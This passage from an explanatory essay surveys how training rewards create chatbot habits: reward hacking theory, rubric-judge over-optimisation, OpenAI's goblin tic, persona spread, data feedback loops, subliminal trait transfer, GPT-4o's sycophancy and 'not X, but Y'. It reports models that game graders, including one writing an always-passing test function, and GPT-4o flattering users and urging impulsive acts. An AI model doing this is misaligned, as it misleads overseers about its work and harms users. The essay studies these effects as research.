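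Among models of the same size, the usual training statistics (loss and accuracy in picking the preferred answer) were not clearly related to the win rate.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

These experiments measure a decline after it has happened. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a decline is possible at all. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

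J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable with respect to the owner's values, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much to the owner.

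The main theorem is that if the set includes every policy, even those that act at random, two rewards are always hackable unless one of them is constant or they rank all policies identically. A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose the true reward is 2 for an excellent answer, 1 for an adequate one and 0 for a wrong one, while the proxy gives 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the adequate answer averages 1 on both. A policy that gives the excellent answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time averages 1.2 on the proxy but 0.8 on the true reward.

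Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes in a corrected version of the theorem. But training can change a language model's probabilities by very small amounts, so the discouraging result is probably more relevant to chatbots.

Hackability is a property of two rewards, so a proxy can be hackable even if no model has exploited it. Almost every real proxy is hackable in this sense, including many that have produced good chatbots. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward among the starting policy's answers is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. By this standard, training may give up part of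 its gains as long as the model does not end up worse than it started.

### Newer models and AI judges

AI judges that grade answers against written criteria can produce the same curves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

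In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A judge that was always too strict or too lenient by the same amount could not cause such a fall, but one whose errors changed with the answers could, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, so part of the steeper fall may have come from answers being cut off.

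A more accurate judge reduces reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

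In about a third of the false credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In others, the judge inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

A newer judge does not always solve the problem. In *MetaRubric* (2026), training rewards rose while a panel's scores fell, whether the judge was GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the reward was for information entirely missing from the answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise notes that better reasoning does not necessarily make a judge harder to exploit.

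These experiments also add to the limited evidence on the effect of policy size. With the weaker judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that false credits rose by about 25 points in policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the average score late in training was 16 to 22 points below the peak for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with no steady trend by size.

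Even an accurate judge can only apply the criteria it has. Models that graded by the criteria rated the policy trained with the stronger judge higher than the original, but models asked for an overall verdict without the criteria rated the original higher. Many criteria covered only whether an answer contained a certain piece of information. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

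### Were the goblins a case of over-optimisation?

Showing over-optimisation requires curves of both the proxy reward and the true reward. OpenAI published neither for the Nerdy training. It reported no fall in overall quality, and it contrasted the goblins with faults that show up through "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric". The published evidence therefore doesn't show that the true reward peaked and then declined.

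The goblin habit easily meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability. If two versions of GPT-5.4 differ only in how often they mention goblins, and the version with more mentions scores higher on the Nerdy reward while users prefer the other, then the Nerdy reward is hackable relative to users' preferences. But nearly any reward would meet this definition, so meeting it is not very informative. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires the policy that maximises the Nerdy reward to be worse overall than the model from which training started. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the trained models were worse overall.

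More accurately, the reward was misspecified and training exploited it. The error also had a different source from the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their proxies were wrong because they had learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly, so more data and larger proxies helped. They note that their set-up leaves out errors in which the labels themselves don't match what people want. If the Nerdy reward faithfully measured playful language, but its definition of playful language included too many goblins, a more accurate copy of the reward would have had the same fault.

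A style tic can spread while the average answer is still getting better, because training changes many things at once. Suppose training makes explanations clearer, which raises their true reward by 0.30 on average, but also raises the share of answers with a gremlin from 0.1% to 12.9%. If a gremlin lowers an answer's true reward by 0.2, the average loss is 0.128 · 0.2, or about 0.03, leaving a net gain of 0.27. The gremlins would outweigh the improvement only if each one lowered the reward by more than 2.3. The average starts to fall only when further training raises the reward less through clarity than it lowers it through additional gremlins. OpenAI's figures do not show whether its models had reached that point.

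*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how a bonus for certain words affected training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an ordinary judge, and 44.4 after training with the bonus. As the favoured words spread, they reduced the model's improvement to less than half of what ordinary training achieved. On instruction-following tasks, the same kind of bonus lowered the score from 31.7 to 27.3, while ordinary training raised it to 33.3. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training with the bonus would have noticed a problem on the instruction-following tasks but not on HealthBench.

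Rare habits are especially hard to see in an overall score. By the upper limit calculated earlier, ChatGPT used "goblin" at most 3.75 times per 100 responses. If each mention cut the chance that a user prefers the new model's answer to the old one's from 50% to 40%, the new model's overall win rate would fall only to 49.6%. It would take about 71,000 comparisons for that drop to reach two standard errors. Among Nerdy responses alone, where every answer would mention a goblin at this limit, 100 comparisons would be enough.

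## How a rewarded style spreads to other settings and later models

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward under a single system prompt, but mentions of goblins also appeared in ChatGPT's other personalities and in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality. This can happen because training under one prompt can change a model's answers under other prompts, and because a later model can pick up a habit from text that an earlier model wrote.

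### Why a reward under one prompt affects the others

A system prompt is text at the start of the model's input. The same parameters process it whether it describes a playful mentor or a polite secretary, so there is no separate Nerdy model for the reward to adjust. When an answer containing the word "gremlin" scores well, training changes the parameters that made the word likely. Some of these may matter only when the prompt describes a playful mentor. Others, such as those that connect faulty machines with "gremlin", operate under every prompt.

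In a simplified model, suppose the log-odds that a response to prompt s mentions a gremlin are a + b(s), where a is the same for all prompts and b(s) depends on the prompt. If training under the Nerdy prompt raises a by u and b(Nerdy) by v, the odds grow by a factor of exp(u + v) under that prompt and exp(u) under all others. When v is close to zero, these factors are nearly equal. This would match OpenAI's observation during training that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Equal growth leaves the ratio between the two rates unchanged, so mentions can remain far more common under the Nerdy prompt.

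The usual KL penalty does little to stop this kind of spread because it applies only to the prompts used in training. If every prompt in a training run starts with the Nerdy instructions, the penalty doesn't count changes in the model's answers under other instructions.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some habits stay with the prompt under which a model learned them, while others spread to other prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when there is no system prompt, and that this persona also influences its answers under other prompts. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes the shared persona, so the habit spreads, whereas training under a prompt that evokes a very different character mostly changes that character.

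To test this, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, confirming a user's wrong answers, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. They taught each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They generated the goblin examples by instructing Qwen3-4B to act as a nerdy mentor and put a goblin in every answer. In one, a user asks for the time in Perth and receives ancient goblin wisdom.

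For each model, they measured the narrowness of the habit:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

They also measured each prompt's distance from the default persona before any fine-tuning. They gave the model 10,000 web texts, once with the prompt and once without a system prompt, and averaged its internal activations at the last input token in each case. The distance was the cosine distance between the two averages.

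Habits stayed narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract calls this a correlation with similarity, but the figures are for distance.) The correlation's strength varied by behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues warn that distance can only roughly rank prompts and can't be used to estimate how far a particular habit will spread.

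Models that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default, also mentioned them often under other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Llama mentioned them in 60.1% and 50.5%, respectively.

A habit learned under an unusual prompt can still spread to other prompts. In another experiment, Llama learned to give risky financial advice under the prompt "The session number is 849172." It then gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that prompt and 48.8% with others. The session number is distinctive text, but it does not give the model a different character to play. When the training prompt instead described an alchemical homunculus, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%.

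To look for the habits inside a trained model, Zhao and colleagues also replaced its activations at one layer with those of the untrained model. They did this either at the tokens of the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt. Narrow habits depended more on the system prompt's tokens and broad habits more on the reply markers, which suggests that the model has attached broad habits to something present in every conversation.

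### Changing the distance

A correlation across prompts could have other causes, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, which describes an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. First they trained Qwen to respond to web texts under this prompt as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Then they taught it the behaviours under the same prompt.

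Compared with a model that had skipped the first step, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, and that of reward hacking fell from 18.5 to about zero. But the narrowness of goblin mentions fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. Goblin mentions remained closely tied to the mentor prompt even when the prompt's measured distance from the default was almost zero, so something besides distance must affect how far a habit of style spreads.

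Earlier training can have a similar effect. When Qwen first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, the sycophancy it later learned under other prompts had an average narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. Commercial chatbots go through many rounds of training, so an earlier round on one behaviour could make a later habit spread more widely.

The effect looked larger when both stages trained the model to mention goblins, with narrowness falling from 63.5 to 4.8 points. That comparison is harder to interpret because, after the first stage alone, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under prompts other than the one used in the second stage. The rate was 68.0% after both stages and 0.4% after the second stage alone.

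The second stage spread much further after the first in percentage points, but it may not have in relative terms. Going from 46.4% to 68.0% multiplies the odds of a goblin mention by about 2.5. If the untrained model mentioned goblins in fewer than 0.16% of answers, which seems likely, the second stage alone multiplied the odds by at least as much. An effect can look narrow in percentage points despite large relative growth from a very low rate, which is the kind of growth OpenAI reported outside Nerdy.

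### Does the theory explain ChatGPT's goblins?

The Nerdy prompt describes a distinctive character, so the theory predicts that a habit of mentioning goblins rewarded under it should stay mostly within that setting. Measured by how often the word appeared, it did, with "goblin" about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. When Qwen was trained to mention goblins under one of three persona prompts, the rate of mentions was 63.8% under that prompt and 0.4% under others, a ratio of about 160.

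The proportional growth is harder to explain. For mentions to have grown by the same factor everywhere in that experiment, the untrained model would have had to mention goblins about 160 times as often under the training prompts as under the others. That seems unlikely, so most of the growth was probably specific to the training prompts, which means that v was large in the simplified model above. But OpenAI's result implies that v was small.

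Differences in training might account for this. Zhao and colleagues taught goblins by imitation, with a goblin in every example, while OpenAI rewarded a style in which goblins appeared only sometimes. Zhao and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. GPT-5.4 had also gone through far more training under a default persona than a single earlier stage provides.

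The theory also does not explain why the habit spread to some other personalities and not others. Mentions of goblins rose sharply in "Quirky" but fell in "Professional". Zhao and colleagues' measure compares the training prompt with the default and averages over all other prompts, so it cannot distinguish between those two personalities. A simpler idea, that habits spread most to prompts resembling the training prompt, would fit this pattern better, but their correlation does not test it.

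### A penalty that confines a habit

The theory suggests a way to limit the spread. During fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers under the default prompt:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL( original model ‖ trained model ), both under the default prompt

The usual KL penalty would hold back the habit under the training prompt too. This one lets the model change under that prompt and only penalizes it for departing from the original model's behavior when it has no system prompt. In a variant called replay, the researchers replaced the penalty by mixing the original model's default answers into the training data.

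The researchers trained the models to mention goblins using the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", because the habit had spread most easily with that prompt. They then tested the models with many other prompts, one of which was the instruction from OpenAI's Codex not to mention creatures.

| Model | Method | Goblins under training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% |
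| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No penalty | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

Both methods cut the spread by about 90% without weakening the habit under the training prompt. The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but it also reduced the spread to prompts that weren't used in training. This is good evidence that the default prompt and the others have something in common.

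The only test with reinforcement learning involved reward hacking. Qwen was trained on coding problems under a prompt describing an expert programmer, and could get full marks by writing its own test function that always passed. After ordinary training, it did this in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt. Accuracy under the programmer prompt was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after ordinary training and 44.2% with the penalty, though these differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

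In this test, the penalty almost eliminated the trick under the training prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reward can reinforce a trick only after the model happens to produce it, and that the penalty makes the model less likely to do so. That is useful when the behaviour is cheating, but if a developer wants playful answers under one personality, the penalty might also suppress some of the playfulness. Nobody has yet tested the penalty with a reward for style.

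### The loop through fine-tuning data

A habit can also pass from one model to the next, because developers use one model's answers as fine-tuning examples for its successor. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Whether the habit grows depends on how much of the data comes from earlier models and how strongly each round favours the habit.

Let p(t) be the share of answers that mention a gremlin in generation t of a model, just after supervised fine-tuning. The developer then trains the model with rewards and selects some of its answers as examples for the next generation. Let m be the frequency of gremlins in the selected answers divided by p(t). If these answers make up a fraction η of the next fine-tuning set, and gremlins occur with frequency q in the rest, then

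p(t+1) = (1 − η) · q + η · m · p(t)

This assumes that each new model reproduces the frequency in its data and that gremlins are still rare. The habit grows with each generation if η · m is greater than 1. If η · m is less than 1, the frequency settles at (1 − η) · q / (1 − η · m), which is still above q whenever m is greater than 1.

Suppose half the data come from the previous model, gremlins appear in 1 of every 10,000 examples from other sources, and the first model mentions them in 10 of every 10,000 answers. The table shows mentions per 10,000 answers.

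| Generation | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 36.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 82.5 |

With m = 1, the habit fades as examples from other sources dilute it. With m = 2, it stays about as common, and with m = 3, it becomes about eight times as common in five generations.

Reward training can multiply the odds of a gremlin by a quite large factor, m. With a labeller preference of 52.4% and a KL penalty of β = 0.05, m would be about 7 if training reached the optimum. The habit would then grow whenever more than about a seventh of the next fine-tuning set came from the trained model. Without the reward, m would fall to about 1, and training on the model's own output could not sustain the habit by itself.

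Reuse can also turn a habit of one personality into a habit of the default. Suppose developers put Nerdy answers into the fine-tuning set but leave out the Nerdy system prompt. If 5% of the examples came from Nerdy, and goblins were 78 times as frequent there as in other personalities, goblins would be about 4.9 times as frequent in the whole set as in answers outside Nerdy (0.05 · 78 + 0.95). The next model would learn them as part of its default persona, where habits seem to spread most easily. This would explain why GPT-5.5 had more goblins without a Nerdy personality, but OpenAI does not say whether its examples kept their system prompts.

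### Theory of training on selected outputs

Copying alone does not tend to make a word more common, so a tic that keeps growing across several generations of models needs something else that favours it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that copying has no such tendency in the simplest kind of language model, which draws each word independently according to its frequency in the training text. When such a model learns from an earlier model's text, a word's expected frequency stays the same, but its actual frequency varies by chance. A word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. For a word that occurs once in 100,000, a batch of 100,000 words has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that batch can never produce it again. Unselective copying therefore tends to remove rare expressions over time.

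Users' choices alone can spread a rewarded style to later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model generates K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, so choices between two candidates follow the Bradley–Terry model. If every model reproduces its training data perfectly, the average of exp(r) rises with each round until only answers with the highest reward remain.

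When K is very large, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, this gives the ideal policy of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Ten rounds with an uplift of 0.5 would multiply the odds of a gremlin by 148, as in the earlier example with β = 0.1, even though no one trained a reward model. With only two candidates per choice (K = 2) and no other differences in score, each round with the same uplift would make a rare gremlin only about 1.25 times as common.

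Mixing in other data limits this growth. If users choose between pairs, selection can at most double an answer's probability in one round, so m is at most 2. If the chosen answers make up a third of the training data (η = 1/3), then η · m is at most 2/3, and no answer can become more than twice as common as in the other data. This limit accounts only for selection, and reward training between rounds could push m much higher.

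Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and small photographs, not on text. In one experiment, they selected images by how confidently a classifier recognised them, whatever the images showed. Some kinds of object became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them. This skew is closely analogous to a chatbot's tic, since the selection rule did not specify any kind of object, just as a rule that favours playful answers need not specify goblins. When the researchers added real photographs, the mix stayed nearly even and the average reward still rose.

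Users' tastes may also change as they read what the models write. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the loop by moving users' preferences slightly towards the model's average output in every round. Without outside data, a kind of answer that starts with a large enough advantage can take over completely, and users come to prefer it. With enough outside data, the system always ends in the same state, wherever it started. But the assumption that people come to like what they often see may be wrong for verbal tics. ChatGPT's users complained about the goblins, and in Juzek and Ward's first experiment raters turned against abstracts that opened with "delve".

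### Experiments with repeated fine-tuning

The most direct test on language models, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), had a fairly reassuring result. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy and a mystical, effusive tone called "bliss". They then trained a series of models, each on answers from the one before. A language model rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points from the fourth cycle onwards as amplification.

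When each new model started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's answers, traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, the bliss trait lasted for 20 cycles without getting stronger. The superstitious trait grew in one set-up with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Ten repeats of the 24-example set-up with new random seeds did not reproduce the growth. In a similar test with free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

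Preference training gave a different result. Each cycle used direct preference optimisation, with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. When training continued from the latest model, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. This growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model.

The recurrence gives a rough explanation. Imitation without selection has m close to 1, so a trait cannot grow systematically. Preferring the newest model's answers raises m above 1, and continuing from the latest model keeps each gain. The experiments used small datasets and always preferred the newest answers, so they don't show how quickly a habit would grow when users prefer it only slightly.

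The traits that grew also tended to damage the text. In one imitation run, the superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, and under preference training, sentences became very short. A developer would notice such a collapse. But a model that mentions a goblin in 1 answer out of 50 shows no comparable damage, so damaged text is not a reliable sign of a mild tic.

According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's existing biases, provided that learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner combines the examples with its prior expectations, so each generation's text shifts a little towards what the model already expected. This seems to contradict the finding that traits rarely grow, but Roe and colleagues planted new traits through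 fine-tuning, and those traits may not have matched the model's prior expectations. The theorem would be more relevant if pretraining had already made a model favour "goblin" as a word for a comic nuisance, though ordinary fine-tuning may not meet the theorem's condition.

Models inherit style from the text they imitate. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes student models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on different teachers' answers in mathematics and conversation. The researchers listed ten characteristic syntactic patterns for each teacher, and students reproduced their own teacher's patterns more than other teachers' patterns. This remained true after the researchers removed formatting markers that a student could have copied. A mention of goblins in a fine-tuning example is at least as easy to copy as a syntactic pattern.

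### Traits passed through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can sometimes acquire a trait from text that contains no visible sign of it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

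The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They used another model to check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and removed words associated with dolphins. A student model trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, below 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

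These experiments test a preference for an animal rather than a habit of style, such as using animals in metaphors. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests style more directly. The researchers found that an instruction such as "You love cats" works largely by adding one direction, a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. A student trained on numbers generated under that instruction learns a similar vector. They then steered teachers directly towards styles such as pirate speech, Shakespearean language and brevity, and trained students on number sequences from those teachers. A style passed to the student when its vector strongly changed the teacher's own writing. Baby talk and Gen-Z slang, whose vectors had little effect on the teacher, did not transfer.

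Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

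Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a very small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters and pretraining data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. If a developer's next chatbot starts from a new round of pretraining, this hidden transfer is probably weak.

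This transfer could matter more when developers merge specialist models into one. Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences for certain animals passed to the student even though the text never mentioned those animals, partly because the teacher gave their names slightly higher probabilities. Removing the names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model. A specialist trained to be playful could pass on a habit of mentioning goblins in this way even if the word never appeared in the training text.

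Subliminal learning isn't needed to explain the GPT-5.5 goblins, because OpenAI found the creature words in the data. It matters more for what remains after a developer deletes every example containing such a word. Preference data may be especially hard to clean this way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives a teacher model an instruction, such as to adopt a certain character, and scores each pair of answers by how much the instruction raises the teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. Training a student model on the highest-scoring pairs strengthens that trait, even when the student and teacher are different models. The researchers selected those pairs on purpose, but a reward for playfulness also selects answers, so comparisons chosen by it might still teach a model to be whimsical after someone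 has removed every mention of goblins. No published experiment has tested this.

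## Which other habits of chatbots have been traced to reward

OpenAI could explain the goblins fairly well because it had the reward signal, the signal's scores for answers with and without the creature words, and a record of how often the words appeared during training. For other habits, some of this evidence is missing. OpenAI changed its reward signals shortly before GPT-4o began to flatter users in April 2025, but it did not publish scores for flattering answers. Researchers have shown that some public reward models favour the "not X, but Y" construction, but they have not shown this for the private reward models behind commercial chatbots. The evidence is weakest for the dense prose of recent models, where the main support for the idea that training causes it is an experiment on a very small model.

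### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the behaviour on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

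OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was the new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Such a check can fail while it is still in place. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, flattery lowers the total score by 0.06. If the primary signal has 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.02. With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, the ideal policy would cut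 the odds of flattery to a twentieth in the first case and multiply them by 2.7 in the second.

The thumbs signal plausibly favoured flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people. Participants who received validating advice became less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher on preference and trust. But people may rate assistants differently in an experiment than they do when clicking a thumb in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says only that user feedback can "sometimes" favour agreeable answers.

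Most of OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched. Trials of this kind count thumbs-ups, among other things, and OpenAI had just begun rewarding thumbs-ups in training, so a model that had learned to get them through flattery would also have done well in the trial.

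Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The previous version gave more balanced answers, so the update almost certainly caused the flattery. But the rollback undid every change at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, and OpenAI doesn't report training a model with the other changes but without that signal. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part". It had also seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

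### "Not X, but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis*, an essay named after the classical figure of correcting oneself for effect, counts constructions like "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in speeches by people. In informal answers to questions, they used it less than people did (1.3 times compared with 8.2). These two differences (p = 0.03 and 0.05) would not be significant after correcting for seven tests, and the other five genres showed no significant difference. The human speeches also included some by Jefferson and Lincoln, so part of the gap in speeches may be due to the period in which they were written.

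The counts are also uncertain because the counting program makes mistakes. In a check of the Italian version, 82% of the passages it flagged in model-written text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. The rest were mostly ordinary contrasts. If the English version makes mistakes at the same rates, models use corrections in speeches about eleven times as often as people do, rather than twice as often, and in informal answers almost as often as people do (1.1 against 1.4).

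The essay also tests several remedies, all in Italian. The figures are again uses per 10,000 words, and the starting rates differ because the prompts and models differed.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction to write affirmatively (speeches) | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| The same instruction (argumentative essays) | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Keeping the one of six answers with the fewest uses | 59.9 | 20.9 |
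| Having the model rewrite its draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Direct preference optimisation on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

Direct preference optimisation failed even though the model learned to rank the training pairs correctly. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the construction too much, to below the rate among Italian authors, who use it about 12 to 14 times per 10,000 words. Applying only 75% of the fine-tuned change brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3. Applying 25% raised the rate in promotional texts from 68.5 to 96.0. The samples were small, and nobody systematically checked whether the plainer texts kept their meaning.

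An instruction can suppress a habit whatever its origin, so a successful remedy is weak evidence about the cause. The essay attributes the construction mainly to promotional web text and preference training, but describes the second attribution as an inference because it does not compare a base model with a finished one.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. The researchers then had a language model judge whether each use was needed in context, and audited its labels. Of 307 uses by models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with a third of 33 uses by people. In one unneeded case, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title used it to reject an interpretation that nobody had proposed.

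To test whether scoring systems favour the "not X but Y" construction, Peng and colleagues reversed its order to "Y, not X", which keeps the content. When the context did not call for a correction, three of five public reward models scored the original order higher in 68 to 77% of the pairs they did not score equally. A fourth showed a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. Two AI judges also tended to favour the original, and did so no more when the context called for a correction than when it did not. Training on such scores would encourage chatbots to use the construction whether or not a correction is needed.

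The researchers also followed the construction through the training of five families of open models. It became more common from the base model to the fine-tuned model in all five, and rose again after direct preference optimisation in the two families with a checkpoint from that stage. In the preference data for these two, chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction. This is the pattern one would expect if preferences caused the habit. But the rise took place mostly in models that don't overuse the construction. Ten of the twelve checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times for people and 2.4 to 8.7 times for the commercial models.

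### "Rather than" in research papers

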